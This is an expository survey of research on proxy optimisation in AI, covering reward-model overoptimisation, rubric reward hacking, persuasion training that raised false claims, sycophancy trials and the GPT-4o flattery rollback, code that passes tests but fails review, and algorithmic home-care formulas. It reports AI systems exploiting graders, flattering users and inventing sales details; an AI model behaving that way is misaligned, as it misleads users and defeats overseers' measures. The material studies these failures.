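### How far a reward model can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how far developers can optimise answers against a reward model before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. They treated the small model's score as the measure and the gold model's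 score as true quality.

The researchers optimised the measured score in two ways. In the simpler one, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest measured score. In the other, reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise that score. With both methods, the measured score climbed while the gold score rose and then fell.

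For the simpler method, the gold score followed this formula:

gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write, α is the benefit of the first steps, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak when the program picked the best of about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain would be lost at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve and can move a model much further from its ordinary answers, because each step starts from the result of the last.

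Answers were better when the reward model used to score them was larger or had been trained on more comparisons. When Gao and colleagues replaced the language model that wrote the answers, which had 1.2 billion parameters, with one of 6 billion, the answers were better overall, but the gap between measured and true scores was almost the same.

The fall in quality also rules out the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, in which true quality keeps rising with the score.

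*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. The best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the best achievable improvement by only about 40%. The formula helps developers decide in advance how far to optimise, whereas Neth's rule of stopping once results get worse depends on somebody noticing the decline.

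Both experiments are easier than the real problem in one respect. The gold model supplied every comparison, so the small reward models could learn everything that affected its score, and more data reduced their errors. If human raters never consider whether an answer will leave someone more dependent on AI, collecting more of their ratings won't correct that omission.

### Scoring against a list of criteria

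When a language model grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, the grade covers more aspects of quality, but quality can still peak and then fall during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the HealthBench-Hard score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the separate test score fell 22 points from its peak.

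The proposed remedy is to drop a random share of the criteria at every step, so that the model has no fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Other researchers combine several reward models, which Aouad and colleagues say can reduce the damage. These methods make a score harder to exploit, but dropping criteria at random cannot add one that nobody wrote, and several reward models may all leave out the same thing, as Neth said of proxies.

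Checks on a grader can miss the same things the grader misses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the grader used in training with a panel of three stronger models, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Models learned to exploit the weaker grader, and larger models did too. But the panel used the same rubric, so if the rubric for a medical answer did not mention whether a frightened patient would understand it, the panel would not have checked that either.

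### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience and checked whether the training made the models less honest. They used Qwen and Llama, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. A model wrote competing sales pitches for a product, statements for an election candidate or social media posts about a news story. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, picked the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the first model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful.

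Another language model then checked 1,024 new messages for each task. The table gives the results for the version that learned from comments. For the last column, El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after | Change in false claims | Change with the second audience |
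|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | −29% | −3% |

The false claims were often small. One story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model wrote 80 in its post. Another model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not specify the material.

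The percentage increases suggest stronger evidence than the counts provide. Llama's false sales pitches rose from about 23 to about 27 in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to about 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The paper's abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain was Llama's, and the rise in disinformation came from a version of Qwen that had gained only 2.4 points.

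Llama's social media posts, by contrast, became more popular and more accurate. With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly less often. Only misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased for both models, both kinds of training and both audiences. El and Zou count populism as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other, but they accept that it can reflect voters' real views.

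Real people also preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training, choosing them over its earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They saw only the descriptions, so the seller faced no penalty for inventing details. A customer who received a plastic case advertised as silicone could return it and leave a bad review, and training on that response might discourage false claims.

Simulated customers can also be a poor guide to how real ones behave in conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares the two at the same points in a sale. After a sales pitch, 75% of the simulated customers kept considering the purchase, compared with 45% of the real ones. A model trained on the simulated customers would learn to push harder than real customers like, so it might do badly even by its owner's measure.

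Changing what sellers gain from lying can reduce deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates markets where AI sellers come under financial pressure. When the market used warrants, a form of guarantee, as well as seller reputations, deception almost disappeared under rising fees or debt. Sellers also made more profit, and buyers were better off. But in a price war, where sellers had to undercut one another, deception was about as common as with reputations alone.

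### Flattery and the willingness to make up

People's ratings shape AI models, so it matters whether people rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The version in the journal *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third. Participants either imagined themselves in a quarrel or discussed a real one of their own. They were randomly assigned to receive replies that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

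The measured score was the participants' rating of the replies. This score did not include their willingness to repair the quarrel, which represented the unmeasured value. Participants gave all their answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table shows how much higher or lower the answers were after sycophantic replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
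|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, replies in two styles | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

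More apology is not always better. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had judged the participant's character to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

The trials also had no neutral replies, because readers tended to take neutral wording as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies that prompted people to apologise. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral version of an AI model's replies by removing approving language in a second step. In one experiment, 1,099 people talked to either the flattering or the neutral version about a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's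 perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied flattery over a longer period, assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI model, or to none. Those with a model held 12 conversations over three weeks. By the end, users of the flattering model were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral model. They spent just as much time with other people and were no less humble about their own opinions. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

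Developers might improve the ratings by asking about usefulness separately from enjoyment. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Most of them said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. However, Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering replies as "objective" or "fair", so people may not notice the flattery even when asked a more specific question.

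Correcting people's ratings of a model may also leave the harm in place. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering model. Some saw a banner warning that the model might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the model and their wish to use it again, but it did not make them noticeably more willing to repair the conflict or less sure that they were right. A company that measured only trust would conclude that the warning had worked.

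In all these trials, the researchers instructed a model to flatter. The results show that flattery would earn higher ratings, but they do not show that training on ratings produces flattery, which seems to have happened with a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The trials also compared different instructions rather than models of different strength, so they do not show whether stronger models would narrow the gap.

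### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests check whether a program gives the right outputs, but not whether other people can read and maintain it. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts. Staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a passing submission. People had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the original tasks, so the model's work could still save time.

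METR (2026) then asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 submissions from five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Their judgement was noisy. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed. They objected to some for untidy style and to others because the code did not fix the problem.

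Tests can also reject acceptable work. OpenAI points out that a project's tests may be too strict because a developer wrote them to check one particular solution. METR looked for such rejections and found them on only one of 27 tasks.

Newer models did better on both measures, so readability and the other untested qualities did not decline as test scores rose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes a score that rises while quality falls from one that rises while quality stays the same. A maintainer would object to both, but she would have been better off with the older model only in the first case.

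It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, that difference shrank to 4 points, with a very large margin of error. The gap was narrowing in one of the three projects. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better.

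Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. If a language model can learn to judge code as the maintainers do, their objections could become part of the training score. The experiments with medical rubrics suggest that developers would then need a further check on that judge.

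### Losses that nobody thought to check

As in the field studies, researchers could find a loss only in goods that somebody had chosen to check. El and Zou looked for false claims, populism and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. If training had also made every sales pitch sound alike, their checks would have missed it. They acknowledge that no set of checks can cover every way a model might go wrong. Researchers also tend to look where they expect trouble, so these experiments, like Scott's cases, cannot show how often a loss occurs.

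The maintainers could more freely report something unexpected because they could explain their objections in their own words. Other experimenters could give people the same freedom by showing them unlabelled messages from before and after training and asking what had changed. This would still miss anything readers cannot see in a single message, such as whether a thousand people are now getting the same advice.

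The experiments are also short. Most participants in the sycophancy trials had one conversation and then answered questions about what they intended to do. Nobody checked a month later whether they had apologised or were still friends with the other person. Even the three-week study is brief compared with the decades over which Saxon spruce declined. In all of the experiments, people had no chance to change jobs, laws or habits in response to AI.

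Researchers have one advantage over the foresters, who could not replant the old woodland to see what they had missed. If researchers keep the versions of a model from before and after training, along with everything each one wrote, someone who thinks of another value to measure ten years later can check whether the training harmed it.

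## Observations of AI systems in use

Unlike the experimenters, companies and governments that use AI rarely keep a second measure in reserve. If something they don't measure gets worse, a user, an employee or an outside researcher has to notice it.

### A flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company's checks had missed this.

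OpenAI's update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

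Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch. They said the model's tone and style "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions and released the model.

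By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the model's flattery clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. The flattering version had been in use for less than a week, though 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

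The A/B tests correctly showed that users liked the model. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But sycophancy went unmeasured before launch simply because nobody had made a test for it part of the process. OpenAI said it was adding one. It also promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the A/B results look good, which could help with problems that nobody has thought of yet.

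The evidence that the update caused the flattery is strong, because the behaviour appeared with the new version and OpenAI responded by restoring the old one. The evidence that the thumbs-up signal contributed is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison in which it removed one change at a time.

OpenAI could act quickly partly because anyone could recognise the flattery in a single reply. If the update had instead made people slightly less patient with their friends over the following year, OpenAI would not have received complaints about it that weekend.

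### A search through 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues looked for less obvious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They examined whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call these distortions of reality, value judgement and action.

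A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They rated it as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, and as moderate if it endorsed a questionable belief. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded the irrelevant ones and a stronger one graded the rest. Over 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

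Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two kinds of distortion were rarer. When the researchers included moderate cases and all three kinds, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for those about health or society, and under 1% for software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all use, so an average over all conversations understates the risk in personal ones. Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, especially about what other people were thinking or feeling, more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did.

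To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the grading model found | Share of thumbs-up ratings, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
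| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that was not their own | Much lower |

The ratings reversed when people realised something had gone wrong. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a conspiracy theory still believed it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly. Approval ratings can therefore help developers find harms that users recognise, but may reward harms that go unnoticed.

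The higher ratings do not prove that the distortion caused users' approval. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated more cautious replies. Someone who wants support might give a thumbs-up to any sympathetic conversation. The sycophancy trials are better evidence because the researchers assigned replies at random.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies, for instance because the user asked Claude what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of them. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgement changed little as the sets grew. The reward model did not favour such answers, whereas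 raw thumbs-up ratings might have, but training Claude with it would probably not solve the problem either. The result is approximate because the model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent on very similar ones.

In the December sample, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgement, but this is not evidence that none occurred, because their method could detect one only if the user expressed regret or otherwise recognised the problem in the same conversation. Suppose Claude persuades a woman that her husband is "toxic" and she leaves him. She will probably think the judgement was her own, and if she changes her mind three years later, she is unlikely to return to the conversation to say so. The transcript also contains no independent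 record of what she valued before, whereas a reader can check a belief about a government plot against the facts. The grading model did flag some distorted value judgements among the rated conversations, so it can find them when users reveal enough.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued for months, so the new models are unlikely to explain all of it. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users would have rated a conversation to complain about one, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not check whether the same rise occurred in everyday use. They published their findings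 in January 2026, about half a year after the steepest increase.

### Programmers who produce more code

Researchers can say more about causes in programming, because developers' work leaves a dated record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They avoided comparing developers within the same year because some apparent non-adopters may have been using AI privately.

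Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made up to 180% more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (finished versions for others to use). The release figure excludes any effect of the agents that work alone, because they could not publish releases themselves.

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two non-AI products. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23%. This bias could account for some of the gain from AI, but probably not most of it.

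The economists' explanation is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all, and above 1 they would replace each other fairly easily. The number is only suggestive, since it comes from a simplified model fitted to the results for autocomplete.

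Apple's App Store gained about 100,000 new apps in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. But downloads and user reviews did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan noted in a September 2026 summary of the research. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them. The app-store figures have no comparison group, so they do not show how much of the increase is due to AI.

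A company that judged AI by the number of commits would overestimate its benefits. This does not amount to a loss, because developers were still releasing more software than before.

A loss of unmeasured values is more plausible at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The target metric was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

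| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Developers also did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests seems to have remained a fair record of how much code people were changing, although Goodhart's law would lead us to expect it to stop meaning much. As with the English appointments target, an accurate figure rose while something it did not cover declined.

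Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the total roughly tripled, so the share they commented on fell. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as other work by the same developer in the same month. This suggests that reviewers had too much code of every kind to read, not that they were skipping AI's code in particular.

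It is still unclear whether the company lost anything important. If AI reviewers catch as many faults as people do, the company may have saved its engineers some tedious work. But programmers learn how a system works by reviewing one another's code, and the number of reverted changes does not measure that knowledge or show whether working code will be hard to maintain. Developers' output of bug fixes grew 2.6 times, while their output of all pull requests grew 1.8 times, but the researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes were for old faults or new ones.

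He et al. have fairly good evidence that AI raised output. They compared developers with their own earlier work and with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed, and estimated that output rose about 12% at adoption and about 50% by the end of the study. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The evidence on review is only a company-wide trend, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the target, or from that of the company's decision to let software approve some changes automatically. Managers must have known about that decision, but their measure of success did not include it. In July 2026, 13 months after the order, the outside researchers published the decline.

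Human review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, where people continued to review about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it.

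### Home care by formula in Arkansas and Australia

Two governments have used fixed rules to decide how much help disabled or older people get at home. Neither system learns from data or searches for ways to raise a score, so the cases provide evidence about replacing a person's judgement with categories, but little evidence about optimisation.

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their discretion to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). Carers helped with tasks such as dressing and bathing, often for up to 56 hours a week. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and answers to questions about their needs, and assigned each group a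 fixed number of hours. After the change, most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

The people affected knew what they had lost. Around 100 of them went to a legal charity within a year, and most had lost between 20% and 60% of their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. Those who sued put their average cut at 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The department knew how many hours it was awarding, but Legal Aid of Arkansas complained that the department had released no data on who had gained or lost most. The director of the division in charge and some of his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

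The algorithm set the hours, so it clearly caused the cuts. The system's overall harm is harder to judge, because people went to Legal Aid when they had lost hours, and some others had gained them. The state also had reasons for the change. The federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, and a federal official later wrote that the state could not let nurses allot hours at their discretion, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

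In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order protecting the people who had sued. In May 2018 a county judge barred the state from using the algorithm, which by then covered a programme of about 8,800 people, until it had properly adopted a rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The judge ruled, more than two years after the cuts began, that the department had not given the public adequate notice, and he did not need to decide whether anyone was getting too little care. If the state had given proper notice, the same cuts might have stood.

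Australia introduced a similar system on 1 November 2025. Under its Support at Home programme, an assessor visits an older person and enters information into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns one of eight funding levels. The health department says the tool is a rule-based process, not AI, according to HelloCare (2025). In May 2025 official guidance still told assessors that they could adjust the tool's results. A Senate inquiry later heard that the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove that power. One senator asked officials what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and nobody took account of their written observations, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

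Formally, a person still makes every decision. According to internal emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials called "assessment delegates" decide each person's level but must follow the method in the rules. A count of who makes the decisions would therefore record 100% as human, even though no assessor could change a result that seemed wrong.

Frontline workers complained within weeks of the launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, announced an inquiry in April 2026 (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In mid-2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to allow human overrides. The government voted against it, but the minister promised his own mechanism (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight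 of home care algorithm*, 2026). In October the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

The tool's effect on people's health is less certain, because nobody has yet separated it from the effects of other problems. In an interim report in November, a Senate committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and for pushing older people into hospital, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). But about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the programme began, according to the national audit office (ANAO). The Inspector-General of Aged Care (2026) also found that the programme was often speeding up people's decline, but listed flaws in the tool alongside long waits, higher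 prices and the charges people have to pay.

Australian aged-care assessors noticed the problem almost as quickly as ChatGPT's users noticed theirs, but the assessors had no earlier version to switch back to and no authority to correct individual cases. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to allow reviews from January 2027, 14 months after the launch, but only in exceptional circumstances.

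## What surveys and official indicators record and leave out

National statistics may show a loss that no user or employee notices, but only if they include a figure that the loss would change. Governments pay most attention to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. GDP falls when a factory closes but not when neighbours stop speaking to each other. It can also be a misleading measure of what AI does for people. If a student replaces a paid tutor with a free AI model, GDP falls even if she learns just as much.

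### What the main indicators cover

In 2024 the member states of the United Nations asked for a short list of indicators to use alongside GDP. In response, *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31. They include life satisfaction, the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day, and the share who say that most people can be trusted. As an example of what GDP misses, the group points to Northern America, where GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy (the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health) stopped rising in the early 2010s and was falling before the COVID-19 pandemic.

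The group preferred indicators that many countries already publish, and took nearly half of the 31 from the UN's development goals. Many of the people it consulted also warned against politically sensitive or disputed measures. These choices make the list practical, but they favour goods that somebody already measures. The group accepts that the list is incomplete. It says no number can properly represent torture or forced disappearance, and that social cohesion is more than an absence of loneliness.

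The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP deliberately left human control of technology off its list of indicators. It treats good government and well-governed technology as "enablers", meaning conditions that help a society to live well, and it limited the list to outcomes to make it easier to interpret. A country could therefore hand most public decisions to AI systems and still improve its results, as long as health, incomes and satisfaction rose.

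Two older projects cover relationships in more detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published *How's Life?* since 2011. It covers whether people have someone to count on, how much time they spend with others and whether they feel they have a say in what the government does. The Global Flourishing Study, run by researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities with the polling company Gallup, began with more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and surveys the same people every year. Its questions cover close friendships and whether people understand their purpose in life.

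Other publications focus on AI. Stanford University's AI Index collects statistics on research, investment, laws and public opinion. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved, and in 2026 Anthropic added an estimate of how much users leave decisions to Claude. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research and produces no regular statistics.

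| Source | Friendship | Dignity | Trust | Meaning | Skill | Human control | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | No | No | No | No | No | No | Every quarter |
| UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP | Loneliness only | Discrimination and harassment | Trust in other people and the civil service | Life satisfaction only | Reading, mathematics and computer skills | No | Yearly at least, if countries adopt it |
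| OECD | Support from others and time with them | No | Trust in other people and government | Mainly life satisfaction | Test scores of pupils and adults | Feeling of having a say in government | Full report every two to five years |
| Global Flourishing Study | Close friends and satisfaction with relationships | Discrimination | Trust in other people | Purpose in life | No | Feeling of having a say in government | Yearly |
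| AI Index | No | No | Trust in AI and AI companies | No | AI skills among workers | Laws and reported incidents | Yearly |
| Anthropic Economic Index | No | No | No | No | Skills that users' tasks require | How far users delegate to Claude | Several times a year |
| International AI Safety Report | Research on AI companions | Research on sexual deepfakes | No | No | Research on loss of skill | Research on autonomy and loss of control | Yearly |

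Each of the six goods appears in at least one source in the table, but the general surveys contain little or nothing about AI, and the statistics on AI contain almost nothing about friendship or meaning. Nobody can use these sources to find out whether people who leave more decisions to AI lose their sense of purpose, because the data on AI use and the data on purpose come from different people. Adding a few questions about AI to a survey that already follows the same people each year would be a cheap way to start.

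Survey questions about AI would need to distinguish between kinds of use. The World Happiness Report (2026) found that people who use the internet for communication, news, learning or making things tend to be more satisfied with their lives, while those who use it for social media, gaming or idle browsing tend to be less satisfied. A question about total hours online would have mixed these groups. A question about hours spent with AI would likewise group a nurse who uses AI to check drug doses with a teenager who talks to an AI companion all evening.

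An entry in the table is also little evidence of how well a survey captures the good. For *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025), the Digital Wellness Lab asked teenagers how often in the past month they had felt that they belonged to a community, with five possible answers from "never" to "every day". A girl who loves her choir, which meets on Thursdays, might answer "about once a week", while a boy who feels vaguely at home in his city might answer "every day". He would score higher, though she may have far more to lose if her community broke up.

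### How late the figures arrive

GDP is influential partly because statisticians produce it every quarter. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reports that several of the 31 indicators have an average delay of two to four years. The figures on partner violence against women cover nearly 80% of countries but only one year, 2018, so they cannot show whether anything has changed since. If a new AI model began to affect people's friendships in 2026, a figure with a three-year delay would not show the effect until 2029, when most of the model's users would have moved to another one.

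The group wants countries to start publishing the indicators by 2027 and the UN to report on all countries every year from then on. These are still proposals. According to the United Nations (2026), member states met informally in June to discuss how wide the negotiations should be.

The group's members could not agree on a single figure to compare with GDP. One option they considered was average household income, reduced where inequality is high and reduced again where health or the environment is poor. Economists have estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life, but nobody has worked out suitable weights for most of the other goods. The lack of a total may not matter much for spotting hidden losses, since a single score could hide a fall in friendship behind a rise in income, and separate figures would show it.

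### Gallup's survey of young people and AI companions

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey published in November 2026 that covers friendship and AI in the same questionnaire. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, about 68% had asked AI for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion.

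Survey respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. The survey therefore recorded something about these relationships that GDP and the AI Index miss, but it cannot show what caused the difference. Lonely teenagers may turn to AI, or AI may take up time they would have spent with friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also lead to both loneliness and the use of an AI companion. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether AI companions replace human friends or add to them.

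The answers also depend on what people expect. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. Australians may use better products, but they may also expect less of a machine or give higher ratings in surveys. For a similar reason, Gallup's researchers advise caution in comparing these ratings with ratings of human friendships.

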